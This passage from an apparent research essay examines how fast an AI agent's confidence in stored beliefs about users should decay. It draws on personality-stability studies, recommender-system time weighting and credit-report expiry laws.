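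Their explanation combines three processes. Chance events, such as losing a job when a company shrinks, push people in unpredictable directions and lower the correlation. People also choose and bring about surroundings that suit them, which slows the fall. A sociable person, for example, seeks out outgoing friends, who keep her sociable. Influences that never change, such as a person's genes, keep the correlation from reaching zero. In the authors' simulations, scores at age 1 predict scores at age 21 about as well as they predict scores at age 11.

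Measurements at three dates can help show whether people simply drift or whether something about them lasts. In a study by Atherton and colleagues that Schimmack discusses, the average correlation, corrected for measurement error, was 0.68 from the start of college to the end and 0.62 from the end of college to age 40. If people simply drifted, the correlation over the whole period would be the product of the two, 0.42. It was 0.55, so something about these people lasted throughout. This argument doesn't work with uncorrected scores. Among the medical students, the uncorrected correlations were 0.68 for the first part of the course and 0.69 for the second. Their product is 0.47, and the observed correlation over the whole course was 0.56, but measurement error alone could explain the difference.

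Over a whole lifetime, the correlation between early and late measurements of personality may fall very low. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* found much weaker correlations than studies of shorter periods had. But it had only 171 participants at follow-up and measured each characteristic with a single item. Its 63-year interval also matters little for an agent that meets its users as adults and works with them for months or years.

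### Lasting, slow and momentary parts

Latent state-trait theory, a family of statistical models, treats a score as the sum of a lasting trait, the effect of the particular occasion, and measurement error. In the 1990s David Kenny and Alex Zautra added a slowly changing part, in a model they later called STARTS (stable trait, autoregressive trait and state). "Autoregressive" means that each year's value depends partly on the previous year's. Under STARTS, Ines's low spirits in March could reflect how she generally is, a difficult few months or one bad night.

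Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, adapted this approach to correlations pooled from many studies. Their model can be written as

r(t) = R × [(1 − C) + C × S^t]

R is again the reliability. C is the share of the remaining variation that can change, and S is the yearly stability of that changing share. As t grows, the last term approaches zero and the correlation levels off at R × (1 − C).

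Lasting influences accounted for 83% of the reliable variation in personality, and changing influences (C) for the other 17%. C was between 42% and 56% for life satisfaction, self-esteem and affect (how good or bad people generally feel). Affect had the least reliable measures, partly because a passing mood influences people's answers about how they usually feel. After Anusic and Schimmack allowed for this, affect was as stable as life satisfaction and self-esteem.

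These shares set lower limits on an agent's confidence. With a starting confidence of 0.9 and a base rate of 0.3, confidence in a belief about personality would never fall below 0.80, and confidence in a belief about general well-being would level off between 0.56 and 0.65.

The figure for personality is probably too high. The 2016 model implies that correlations over ten and twenty years should be about equal, but Replication Index acknowledges that they were not in MIDUS, a long-running study of American adults. Schimmack has elsewhere put the lasting share at about 70% and at over 50%. The share is hard to estimate because three measurement dates are too few to tell lasting from changing variation, according to Replication Index's *Open SOEP no significant personality change over 12 years* (2019), and few studies have four. For intervals under ten years, models with and without a lasting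 part make similar predictions, so a developer can put off choosing between them.

### One conversation is weak evidence of a trait

William Fleeson (2001) had people report several times a day, for two to three weeks, how they were behaving at that moment. The typical person's reports covered nearly the full range of the scales, from talkative and bold at some times to quiet and withdrawn at others, but each person's average was almost perfectly stable. An agent that meets a user once sees a single sample of behavior that varies widely, and it cannot tell whether that sample is typical.

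Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of the variation in how low users seem in a conversation comes from lasting differences between them, 20% from conditions that last for weeks, and 50% from the particular day and the agent's misreadings. If Ines seems much lower than the average user in one conversation, the best estimate of her lasting level is only 30% of that distance from the average. If she seems equally far from the average across ten conversations spread over a year, the estimate rises to 81% of the distance. If all ten take place in the same fortnight, it is only 55%, and more conversations in that fortnight could not raise it above 60%, because they would all be affected by whatever she was going through at the time.

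The agent that watched Ines for ten days in March had plenty of evidence about how she was that month, but little about what she is like in general. If its record counted supporting messages without noting how far apart in time they were, its conclusion would look much firmer than it was.

An agent needs observations spread over many months before it can let a passing state decay towards the user's own average. It could then keep two numbers for Ines's mood, a long-run level that moves slowly and a recent departure from it that fades within weeks. By May the departure would have faded, and if her long-run level was fairly cheerful, the agent would assume she was cheerful again.

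Sometimes a person's average also changes. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026) compared survey answers about patience, meaning how much weight people give to money they will receive later, before and after an Italian earthquake in 2009. People interviewed within weeks of the earthquake were much less patient than people interviewed earlier that year. The affected group was still less patient in 2011 and 2013, and apparently in 2020, although few of its members remained in the survey by then. An agent that treated the drop as temporary would have returned to its old estimate and been wrong for years. In the first weeks, an agent could not have told from a user's answers whether this was a lasting change or a bad month, so the earthquake was the better clue.

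### Attitudes, risk and habits

In 1941 the psychologist Mason Crook proposed that abilities last longest, followed by personality and then attitudes, though he had little data on attitudes.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020) tested two accounts of how attitudes behave. In one, people actively update their views and keep the new ones. In the other, people have settled dispositions and depart from them only temporarily. Interviewing people three times makes it possible to distinguish the accounts, because a change between the first and second interviews should still be visible at the third under active updating, but not under settled dispositions. Across 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the answers fitted settled dispositions better. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and on public behaviour and high-profile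 issues. A user who says something out of character about politics has probably not changed her mind for good, and her earlier statements remain good evidence of her views.

Appetite for risk is a harder case, because its apparent stability depends on how researchers measure it. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, analysed 358 measures with data from 579,114 people. Some measures are based on how willing people say they are to take risks, some on how often they report doing risky things, such as drinking or smoking, and some on tasks with real or hypothetical money at stake. Average reliability was 0.61 for stated willingness, 0.60 for reported frequency and only 0.25 for the tasks. Within the frequency measures, it ranged from 0.18 for unethical behaviour to 0.91 for smoking.

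Once the model had set random error aside, the pattern of change over time was comparable for all three types of measure, so the choices people make in such tasks do not seem to reflect a faster-changing trait. The tasks are noisy from the start. An agent that sees a user make one gamble should therefore give the belief "likes risk" low confidence on the first day, but should not make that confidence decay faster, because the noise has nothing to do with the belief's age.

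Different measures of risk preference also barely agree with one another. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17, and between measures of different types it was about 0.1 or less. Poor reliability explained less than 1% of the differences in how well pairs of measures agreed. A user who buys volatile shares may well be a cautious driver. An agent that stores only "takes risks" will be wrong about some area of her life from the start. Storing the area the claim applies to would prevent this error, which no decay schedule can fix.

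Habits fall in between. *Intraindividual Variability and Temporal Stability of Mid-Sleep on Free and Workdays* measured the midpoint of people's sleep at intervals of up to five years. The median retest correlation, before correction for error, was 0.65 on free days and 0.54 on workdays, only slightly below typical figures for the Big Five in middle adulthood. The workday figure may be lower because many people's jobs determine when they wake. An agent should probably assume that a habit that depends on a job will last only as long as the job, as Ines's bicycle commute did.

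### Everyday preferences over 13 weeks

Unlike these studies, *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) collected data on the sort of preference an assistant deals with daily, so that the simulated users in a test of AI models would change at a realistic rate.

In one study, 160 people took seven surveys over 13 weeks, about two weeks apart. Each time, they rated the same 52 preferences on a seven-point scale. Some preferences were concrete, such as spicy food, crowded places and the time of day they like to do things. Others were closer to values, such as planning ahead, taking risks and helping others at a personal cost. Participants also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, chose six preferences it might affect, and rated those. Two weeks later, they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the same six again. The dataset contains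 83,024 ratings and 960 reports on planned events.

Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events that had taken place or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this definition (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The ratings that moved that far shifted by 3.64 points on average, more than half the length of the scale. The result depends heavily on the threshold. The share would have been 69.6% with a threshold of one point, 45.7% with two and 6.6% with four.

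Some of these moves must be noise. If no preference had changed but each rating had a 13% chance of moving three points because of careless answering, about 17.5% of events would still have met the definition. Independent noise would produce an average of 2.2 large moves in each qualifying event, but Li and colleagues found 2.6. This clustering suggests that some events did shift several preferences together, although a few erratic respondents could also cause it.

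Comparing these events with cancelled plans would help show whether the events cause the jumps in ratings. If ratings jump just as often when nothing happens, the event can't be the cause. Participants reported cancellations, but Li and colleagues left them out of their estimate and give no separate rate for them. They also don't report retest correlations for the 52 recurring preferences, which would be the most useful figures for setting a half-life. Anyone could calculate both from the public data.

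At the first survey, participants predicted their own ratings two, four, six, eight, ten and twelve weeks ahead, and they made new predictions as the study went on. When a rating differed from its forecast by two points or more, they could explain why. Li and colleagues have not published how accurate the forecasts were. Economists have found that people underestimate how much their tastes will change, an error called projection bias. If these forecasts show the same bias, an agent that set expiry dates by asking users how long their preferences would last would keep many preferences too long.

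The main result implies a very rough half-life. In the events that qualified, an average of 2.6 of the six ratings jumped, so about 7.6% of all event-linked ratings jumped this way within two weeks. If every jump were real and permanent, and new experiences kept coming at the same pace, half of these preferences would have jumped after about four months. That is almost certainly too short for preferences in general, because the participants had picked these six expecting the event to affect them, some jumps were noise, and others probably reversed.

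The sample was also unusual. All but one of the 160 participants were reported to be between 18 and 39, and 139 worked in data annotation or AI training. Everyone in the dataset completed all seven surveys, which suggests they were more conscientious than most people, and perhaps more settled.

### What a group's correlation leaves open about one person

A retest correlation of 0.8 can arise when everyone drifts a little, or when four people in five stay exactly the same and the fifth changes so completely that the old score doesn't help predict the new one. In either case, a schedule that keeps 80% of the gap between a user's old score and the average would be well calibrated across the whole group. In the second case, though, an agent using that schedule would be too unsure about most users and much too confident about the rest, and it could not tell from the correlation which kind of user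 it has.

Two surveys a year apart also miss changes that reversed in between, but an agent that talks to someone every day will encounter them. Retest correlations depend on how much the people in the study differ from one another, so a trait on which they were all much alike can have a low correlation even if each person barely changed.

The group figures work best as a starting decay rate for a new user, which the agent then adjusts as it learns how steady that person is. A few users will have steady tastes but unsettled lives, and others the reverse.

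### From stability to half-lives

The last column of the table below is derived from the studies, but none of them recommends it. A "floor" is the share of the gap between the initial confidence and the base rate that should remain no matter how old the belief gets.

| Kind of attribute | Measured stability | Suggested half-life or floor (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| Broad personality traits in adults | 0.98 a year, corrected for error | Half-life of about 34 years, or a floor of 50% to 83% |
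| Personal values | 0.96 to 0.99 a year, corrected | Half-life of 17 to 59 years |
| General well-being and self-esteem | 44% to 58% of reliable variation is lasting | Floor of 44% to 58% |
| Mood on a given day | Varies widely around a stable personal average | Days to weeks, towards the user's own average (a judgement, not a calculation) |
| Attitudes | Most changes are temporary or error | Long half-life; one unusual answer should fade back towards earlier ones |
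| Stated willingness to take risks | Reliability 0.61; somewhat less stable than personality | Lower initial confidence, then slow decay |
| A single risky choice | Reliability about 0.25 in tasks | Very low initial confidence; no reason for faster decay |
| Sleep timing | 0.54 to 0.65 over up to five years, uncorrected | Years, but shorter if a job sets the hours |
| Everyday preferences linked to a new experience | Several large moves after 17.5% of events | About four months, probably too short |

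Most of these figures describe scores, but agents tend to store labels such as "introverted", and a label goes out of date faster than the score behind it. Suppose a trait follows a bell curve, has a yearly stability of 0.98, and earns the label for everyone above the median. About 6% of the people with the label would have fallen below the median after one year and about 19% after ten, mostly people who started close to it. The label would keep 87% of its gap after one year and 61% after ten, compared with 98% and 82% for the score. An agent that recorded how introverted a user seemed, and how sure it was, would have less to correct later.

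## Decay rates learned from behaviour in recommender systems

Psychologists usually have two or three measurements of each person. A recommender system, the software that picks the next film, product or post to show someone, may record more than a hundred actions by one user in a day. With that much data, a developer can use people's behaviour to estimate how fast old evidence about them loses value.

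### Fitting a rate to the next choice

Recommenders observe purchases, star ratings, likes, how long someone watches a clip and what they scroll past. Very little of this is a statement of preference. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of personal assistants built from more than a million social-media actions recorded at Meta. Only about 5% of the signals were explicit, such as likes and follows, and nearly 64% of the events were posts the user had skipped.

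To fit a decay rate, a developer hides each user's latest choices, predicts them from the earlier ones under several candidate half-lives, and keeps the half-life with the smallest error. Suppose a viewer picked thrillers for eight of ten films two months ago, two of ten last month and three of ten this month, and the developer hides this month's choices. Equal weights predict 50% thrillers. A half-life of one month gives the older films half the weight of the newer ones and predicts 40%, and a half-life of half a month predicts 32%. The Brier scores on the ten hidden choices are 0.250, 0.220 and 0.210, so the shortest half-life has the smallest error. Twenty films are far too few to trust that result for one viewer, but a large service can repeat the test on millions of viewers.

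The fitted rate measures how well old behaviour predicts the next choice. That depends on changes in taste, but also on new releases, holidays and the service's own recommendations. Those recommendations produce some of the clicks that seem to confirm them.

### A separate rate for each user and kind of item

An early design came from Ding and Li (2005), in *Time Weight Collaborative Filtering*. Their system predicts a user's rating of an item from the same user's ratings of similar items, and gives recent ratings more weight:

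predicted rating = Σ(rating × similarity × e^(−λt)) / Σ(similarity × e^(−λt))

Here t is the age of a rating in days and λ is the decay rate. In their example, a man gave *The 39 Steps* five stars three years ago and *The Bourne Identity* two stars last month. If both films are equally similar to the thriller he is considering, the system predicts 3.5 stars without decay. With λ at 1/1000 it predicts 2.8, and with λ at 1/100 it predicts 2.0.

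Ding and Li argued that a single decay rate is not enough, because some people change faster than others and the same person may keep one interest much longer than another. Their algorithm sorts items into groups by how people rated them. For each user and group, it tests a range of decay rates by predicting each rating from the others, and keeps the rate with the lowest average error. They reported substantially better precision than the same method without time weights.

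This way of choosing a rate has two weaknesses. If a user has only four or five ratings in a group, the rate that scores best could easily do so by chance. The hidden rating can also come from any point in the user's history, so the test partly rewards a rate for predicting old choices from newer ones, although the system is meant to predict future choices.

The paper defines T₀ as a half-life but sets λ to 1/T₀, which leaves 37% of the weight after T₀ days instead of half. A developer who copied the formula and entered 180 days would get an actual half-life of about 125 days.

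A more basic limitation for agents is that the passage of time alone never changes a prediction, because the formula divides by the total weight. If the man rates nothing for five years, both of his weights shrink in the same proportion and the predicted rating stays the same. Unlike the Kalman filter, time weights don't lower the system's confidence when no new evidence arrives, so an agent using a time-weighted average would assume indefinitely that Ines still rides her bicycle.

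### Koren's case for keeping old data

The strongest evidence against simple decay comes from film ratings. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, used more than 100 million ratings that about half a million Netflix customers gave to 17,770 films between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. Each customer's test ratings came later than their training ratings. Koren tried exponential decay at many rates on two kinds of model. Accuracy improved as the decay got weaker and was best with no decay.

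Customers' behaviour did change over those six years. The average rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to above 3.6 in early 2004, and individual customers changed their tastes and their use of the scale. But Koren found that many old preferences persisted, and that most customers had given so few ratings that the system needed all of them. Old ratings also helped the system learn which films go together. If thousands of people liked the same two films, that is useful to know even if they watched them in 2001.

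The last of these reasons does not apply to an agent's memory of one person, because the agent learns nothing about anyone else from Ines's old commute. The Netflix result is therefore weaker evidence against decay in agents than it first appears. The point about scarce data applies even more strongly to agents, which often have a single remark where Netflix had dozens of ratings.

Koren's alternative was to model the change. The starting point is a simple sum. If the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average and Joe is a critical viewer who gives 0.3 less, then Joe's expected rating of *Titanic* is 3.9. Joe's part of the sum can then vary with the date. A Chinese-language blog post on the paper, *collaborative filtering with temporal dynamics* (2021), gives the formula:

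b(t) = b + α × dev(t) + b_t

The first term is Joe's lasting tendency. The second is a gradual drift, where dev(t) measures how far day t is from the middle of his rating history and α is his own rate of change. The third applies to a single day. If Joe comes home in a bad mood and rates everything half a star lower, the third term accounts for the half star. The model would predict 3.4 for *Titanic* that evening and 3.9 again the next day, and his lasting tendency would hardly change.

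According to the blog post, the one-day term made a significant difference in the tests. The complete model, which also lets a customer's tastes change, beat the results previously reported on the Netflix data. Other researchers had noticed such effects in the data but had trouble using them, according to Communications of the ACM. It quoted Charles Elkan, a judge of the Netflix competition, as calling Koren's paper the first to model them well.

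The three terms resemble the lasting, slow and momentary parts that psychologists separate in the STARTS model. Separating them lets a system keep all of its old data without being misled by one bad evening. The system learns what it can about Joe from that evening's ratings but leaves his bad mood out of later predictions. Koren did not try to forecast how anyone's taste would change, which seemed too difficult with so little data per person.

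Members of a household often shared a Netflix account, so some apparent changes in taste came from a different person rating films. Koren suggested treating ratings made close together as one person's. An agent on a family tablet has the same problem, which no decay rate will fix.

Decay does help in some settings. *Time-aware Collaborative Filtering with the Piecewise Decay Function* (2010) tested a time-weighted method on Delicious, a web bookmarking service, and reported hit rates 11% to 63% higher than those of the comparison methods. People may bookmark pages for whatever they are working on that month, while a liking for thrillers can last for decades. If so, the two results don't conflict, and the best decay rate is likely to differ between products.

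### Separate profiles for lasting and passing interests

Many recommenders keep two profiles of each user and combine them when ranking items. The long-term profile uses the user's whole history and changes slowly, while the short-term profile uses the last few actions or the current session.

Suppose cooking normally makes up 10% of what someone watches, and rises to 60% in the week before she gives a dinner party. If the short-term profile has reached 60% and has a half-life of three days, the extra 50 points shrink to about 2 within two weeks of her going back to her usual viewing. The long-term profile will hardly have changed. With a single profile whose half-life is between the two, the system would be slow to recommend more cooking before the party and would keep recommending it long afterwards.

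Long-term preferences and short-term intents can also need different amounts of evidence. In the pipeline that Jiang and colleagues used to infer what each user liked, an explicit action in support of a preference counts for one point and an implicit one for half a point. A long-term preference needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit, while a short-term intent needs only 3. An agent can sensibly follow the same pattern. It can accept "is planning a cruise" on little evidence, provided it drops the belief soon after the cruise departs.

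A newer design learns how much of the past to keep. Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *WASP*, compress what a language model knows about a user into a fixed-size set of numbers, from which their system generates small adjustments to the model's weights. Before it reads each new batch of the user's texts, the system mixes the old numbers (Z) with a starting set shared by all users (Z⁰):

mixed state = (1 − Λ) × Z⁰ + Λ × Z

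Training sets Λ, which can differ between parts of the state. The formula has the same form as one for confidence that decays towards a base rate, except that the decay happens with each batch instead of each day. Knowledge held in a model's weights can therefore fade without retraining, although nobody can use Λ to expire one chosen belief.

Xie and colleagues tested this on simulated film fans who stated which genres they liked and later reversed some of those opinions. The system got every reversal right and kept 99.7% of the preferences that the update did not mention. A rival method, which encoded the new batch separately before merging it with the old state, got 32.9% of the reversals right and kept 89.8% of the unmentioned preferences. The simulated users stated their changes of mind explicitly, which real users rarely do.

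### How much real users change

Jiang and colleagues followed 1,554 interests through their data and found that 77% were reinforced, meaning the user kept coming back to them. Another 13% were diminishing, 8% were emerging and 1% were brief bursts. If 13% of interests disappeared every 30 days, half would be gone in about five months, but the real decline is probably slower because a diminishing interest has not disappeared.

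These percentages are weaker evidence about individuals than they seem. To protect privacy, the dataset creates each synthetic user by resampling the actions of about ten real people with similar interests, so a trajectory may not match any real person's. The requirement for repeated evidence favours interests that last. The 30-day window is also too short to show a hobby fading over a year, and an interest may diminish because the feed stopped showing it or steered the user towards something else.

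The same study tested whether AI models stop relying on preferences that have expired. GPT-5.5 relied on an outdated preference in 25.7% of cases when it used notes it had written and revised itself, and in 51.4% when it used Mem0, a commercial memory product that stores short dated facts and retrieves the ones closest to the question. Coding agents that searched the raw history themselves did so in 37% to 40% of cases. In typical failures, the models treated an old plan for a cruise or a past interest in resin art as current. Storing dates with facts, as Mem0 does, helps only if the model takes the dates into account.

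*MEMOIR* (Bae, 2026) presents a recommender that models how a person changes over time. It divides a person's Amazon reviews into months, has a language model encode each month, and combines the person's current state, the direction of change and a predicted next state. Over 99,355 users, it tied with UniSRec, the best existing system in the comparison, scoring 0.0643 to UniSRec's 0.0641 on a measure of how near the top of the list the right product appeared.

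MEMOIR and UniSRec tied overall on that measure, but the results varied with how much users changed. MEMOIR did better for the quarter of users who changed most (0.0653 against 0.0612) and slightly better for the quarter who changed least (0.0714 against 0.0703). It did worse for the half in between (0.0578 against 0.0610). In every group, UniSRec got the right product into the top ten more often. Bae has no explanation for the pattern. Removing any one of the parts of MEMOIR designed to track change altered the overall score by less than 2%, so the gains may have little to do with tracking change.

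Bae's measure of change is also doubtful. The score depends partly on how much a user's product categories differ from month to month and partly on how many products are new to that user. By this standard nearly everyone changes all the time, since 92.2% of the products in a typical month were new to the user. But someone who buys a charger in March and boots in April probably just doesn't need a second charger. An agent that mistook variety for change would discard many correct beliefs.

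Xie and colleagues measured the value of old evidence more directly by giving a language model a sample of text and checking how well it predicted what a user wrote next. The table shows the prediction error (lower is better).

| What the model read first | Amazon reviews | Research abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| The user's most recent texts | 2.451 | 1.993 |
| A random earlier batch by the same user | 2.474 | 2.041 |
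| The user's oldest texts | 2.497 | 2.054 |
| Nothing | 2.523 | 2.046 |
| Another user's texts | 2.539 | 2.058 |

For both reviews and abstracts, the user's most recent text was the most useful. The user's oldest text was better than another user's, but another user's text was worse than none. The oldest reviews still provided about 36% of the benefit of the most recent ones, while the oldest abstracts did slight harm, perhaps because researchers move to new subjects and an early paper points the model to the wrong one. An agent that helps someone write could reasonably keep old reviews at reduced weight and leave out old abstracts, even though both are samples of that person's writing.

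### Differences between situations

Behaviour can look unstable because the situation changed, even if the person did not. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score posts by 1,667 Reddit users on 26 traits, values and motives. Each user contributed three posts, all from different communities. The researchers attributed 74% of the variation to differences between posts by the same person and 26% to stable differences between people, and concluded that state outweighs trait. The study provides no decay rate because it compared posts across communities rather than over time.

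Its 26% is also very close to what noise alone would produce. Even if posts had scores unrelated to their authors, averages of three posts would still differ between authors by chance. Without a correction for this, 25% of the variation would be attributed to stable differences. Harry and colleagues acknowledged that their figure was probably inflated. Harry and Feng applied a correction to the Big Five scores in the same data in *Personas Are Not People* (2026), and the share fell to about 1%.

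The data show, as Fleeson's did, that a single sample reveals very little about someone's lasting character. But neither figure shows that people lack stable traits. The two scoring methods in the original study barely agreed, with an average correlation of 0.06 for the same trait, so much of the variation within a person must be measurement error.

Better measurements of other things show the opposite. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) found that 61.2% of the variation in how far people's survey answers lay from each question's average was stable. Most of the stable part was specific to how a given person answered a given question, and only 6.4 percentage points came from a person's general tendency. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), where people rated personalised messages, stable differences between raters accounted for more than half of the variation in most ratings.

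An agent does better to store the setting along with the belief, as with appetite for risk. If it stores only "wants short answers" instead of "wants short answers when debugging", a long chat about holiday plans will look like evidence that the user's preference has changed.

### Google's three-week interest profile

For a time, Google's Chrome browser kept an inferred profile of each user with a built-in expiry. The Topics API, which Google began to roll out in 2023, let websites choose advertisements without following a person from site to site. Each week the browser matched the sites a user had visited to a public list of several hundred subjects, such as fitness or travel, and picked the top five. A participating site could receive up to three topics, one for each of the past three weeks. The browser replaced each topic with a random one 5% of the time. Google left sensitive categories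 such as race and sexual orientation off the list, and users could see their topics and block them.

Under this scheme, an interest was dropped after about three weeks unless new browsing renewed it. That suited advertising because a lasting interest keeps producing evidence. Even so, if a hobby had an even chance of reaching a user's top five each week, it would be missing from the profile an eighth of the time. Ines's allergy, which she mentioned once, would have expired by mid-May.

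In October 2025, Google said it would retire Topics and most of the related Privacy Sandbox tools, citing low adoption. It had already abandoned its plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, so advertisers could keep using them to track people and had little reason to switch. The end of Topics is therefore poor evidence about whether a three-week expiry made the profiles less useful.

### What carries over to agents

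The users in Jiang and colleagues' data averaged more than 4,000 actions each in 30 days, and a recommender detects within seconds whether someone skipped its latest suggestion. An agent may have only one remark about a user's health and never receive evidence that it was wrong. If the agent assumes in December that Ines is still in a low mood and leaves out an energetic suggestion, it gets no feedback on whether she would have welcomed it.

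Recommenders also fit their decay rates to minimise the average error over all predictions, most of which hardly matter, since a user can scroll past a bad film suggestion. A rate fitted this way gives no special protection to a rare but important belief, such as that the user has an allergy.

Researchers who test agents have to compensate for the missing behavioural record. For *VitaBench 2.0*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hand-wrote more than 2,000 preferences for 56 simulated users and decided which would appear, change or lapse as the tasks went on. Such a test can show whether an agent notices a change, but a decay rate fitted to it would only recover the pace of change its designers chose.

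The fitting method does carry over if a provider pools many users and asks some of them directly. Suppose its agent inferred a certain kind of preference about many users 360 days ago. The provider asks 100 of them, chosen at random, and 45 confirm that the belief still holds. With an initial confidence of 0.9 and a base rate of 0.3, the implied half-life is 180 days, with a range of about 100 to 285 days from sampling error. That is precise enough to rule out both a 30-day schedule and a 20-year one. The provider would need to ask 100 short questions for each kind of belief, but it would not need to record anyone's clicks.

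## Expiry dates set by law in credit reporting

Credit bureaus also infer a trait from behaviour, but in many countries the law sets when their evidence expires. A bureau collects records of how people borrow and sells reports on them to lenders. A person's file lists her loans and cards, how much she owes, which payments came late and whether she has gone bankrupt. These observations are used to infer how likely she is to repay. American lenders often rely on the FICO score, a number calculated from the file to predict how she will handle credit over the next 24 months.

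The law sets expiry dates for some of the inputs to a credit score, but not for the score itself. Because the formula recalculates the score from whatever is in the file, the score changes as soon as an input is removed. An agent that stores its conclusions separately from its evidence, as Claude does with its topics, lacks this safeguard.

### The American limits

Congress set the American limits in the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. The table lists the main ones from 15 U.S.C. 1681c, which both govinfo (*Requirements relating to information contained in consumer reports*) and FindLaw reproduce.

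| Record | How long a bureau may report it | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 10 years | The court's order |
| Civil suit, judgment or arrest | 7 years, or until the time limit for legal action has passed if that is later | The date of entry |
| Paid tax lien (a tax authority's claim on property) | 7 years | The date of payment |
| Late payments and most other adverse items | 7 years | For a debt sent to collection, 180 days after the borrower first fell behind |

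The reporting period for a debt in collection runs from the original default, so a collector who buys an old debt can't restart it. Criminal convictions can be reported indefinitely. Under the Act, the limits also don't apply when the report concerns a loan or life insurance policy of $150,000 or more, or a job paying $75,000 or more. Congress set those sums in 1996, and inflation has since brought many ordinary mortgages and salaries within the exceptions.

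The limits apply to credit bureaus, not to lenders. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, points out that a bank could apparently refuse a customer over a 12-year-old bankruptcy that the bank had recorded itself. The law therefore requires bureaus to leave old information out of their reports, but it does not require the information to be deleted.

In the debates in Congress, supporters of the limits argued that keeping a default on file forever would deny people a fresh start, and that old information was a less reliable guide to how they would behave. These reasons can call for different time limits. For accuracy, a bureau should keep a record as long as it helps to predict repayment, but giving people a second chance may require dropping it sooner.

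### When a bankruptcy leaves the file

Musto measured what happens when a bureau removes information that still predicts repayment. The data covered 44,353 people whose files showed a Chapter 7 bankruptcy in July 1994, and 20,000 people whose files did not. Chapter 7 cancels most of a person's debts in exchange for whatever property the law does not protect. The bureau removes the bankruptcy flag on a date fixed about ten years earlier, so the removal does not depend on the person's finances at the time. Musto compared how much people's credit scores changed in the tenth year after their debts were cancelled, when the flag was removed, with how much they changed in other years.

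After the bankruptcy flag was removed from their files, people who had scored between the 40th and 50th percentiles of the general population moved ahead of another 19% of the population. Those in the bottom tenth hardly moved. A ten-year-old bankruptcy is surprising in an otherwise good file, but adds little information to a file full of recent missed payments.

Lenders responded quickly. In the tenth year, total card limits rose about $1,800 more than the usual trend for people in Musto's best-scoring group, and about $1,070 more for those in the middle group. Both groups gained roughly one extra card for every four people that year, and nearly one for every two the year after.

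Musto then followed 2,888 people who had lost their flags by April 1996. By September 1997 they owed $8,208 more in total than their 1994 scores and debts predicted. Their scores were about eight points lower than predicted, and they were more likely to be at least 30 days late on a payment. In a separate monthly sample, which included only 96 people who lost flags, the initial gain in score disappeared within a year. Musto concluded that removing the flag led to too much credit and made these borrowers riskier.

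The evidence for this later harm is weaker than for the first jump, because it comes from comparing former bankrupts with people who had the same score but no bankruptcy on file. If the scoring formula gave old bankruptcies too little weight, former bankrupts would have fallen behind more often than their scores predicted even with the flags in place. But the timing favours Musto's explanation, because the extra late payments had not appeared by April 1996, and an error in the formula should have shown up by then.

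The early gains went to former bankrupts with otherwise good files. Lenders accepted risk they could no longer see, and some borrowers took on debts they could not keep up with.

### A fixed date or a fading weight

Credit scores usually give more weight to recent payments than to old ones, which is a form of decay. If the weight of a bankruptcy halved every two years, only about 3% of it would remain after ten, and deleting the record would barely change the score. The jump Musto found means the record still counted heavily after nine years, at least for people whose files were otherwise good. Either the formula reduced its weight too slowly or a bankruptcy that old still helped predict risk. The later rise in missed payments suggests that some of the weight was justified.

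A fading weight is usually more accurate than a fixed expiry date, for the same reason that exponential decay works better than hard expiry when a trait can change at any time. A person isn't much safer to lend to the day after a court order turns ten years old than the day before.

Gradually reducing a bankruptcy's weight in a credit score gives the borrower a weaker second chance than deleting the entry on a fixed date, because the entry stays visible and a lender can still refuse everyone who has ever gone bankrupt, whatever their score. A fixed date also lets the borrower plan ahead and check on the day whether the bureau has deleted the entry. Musto suggests that the prospect of a clean file may lead people to use credit carefully in the years before the flag is removed. It may also make bankruptcy more attractive to people deciding whether to file.

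A system can use both. American credit reporting does, with a score that fades old entries and a law that removes what is left.

### Wages and jobs

In Sweden, a policy change cut the time defaults stayed on file from an average of three and a half years to exactly three. This let researchers compare people whose defaults stayed on file for different lengths of time, for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

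Bos and Nakamura (2014), in *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?*, studied how removing defaults from credit records sooner affected borrowing. Banks tightened their lending standards markedly, and people whose defaults were removed sooner defaulted again more often. Those people still ended up with more credit overall, and total defaults did not rise, so Bos and Nakamura could not rule out that the shorter period was the best one. The tighter standards presumably also affected other applicants, including some with no past defaults.

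The finding on credit is less secure than the finding on repeat defaults. Both versions of the paper associated longer retention with fewer defaults, but the earlier version also associated it with more access to credit. The earlier version reported that under both rules fewer than 27% of people defaulted again within two years of the deletion. Either most people with a default on file were not chronic defaulters, or the clean file gave them a reason to be careful, and the figure can't separate the two explanations. The old record may still be informative, because a 27% risk could be several times the risk for people who had never defaulted.

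The same Swedish change affected wages. In *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, Bos, Breza and Liberman estimated that one more year with a default on file reduced wage earnings by $1,000 for people on the margins of the formal credit and job markets. Their credit fell by about a quarter as much. Earlier deletion therefore raised these people's wages more than their borrowing. Some of the wage gain may have come at the expense of other applicants, if employers hired these people in their place.

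*Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie and colleagues, 2020) reached a different result using American data. It compared people who filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 13, in which they repay part of their debts under a plan, with those who filed under Chapter 7. Credit bureaus remove Chapter 13 cases after seven years and Chapter 7 cases after ten. The study found that removal led to much higher credit scores and more card and mortgage borrowing. It found no effect on employment or earnings, and the estimate was precise enough to make a sizeable effect unlikely.

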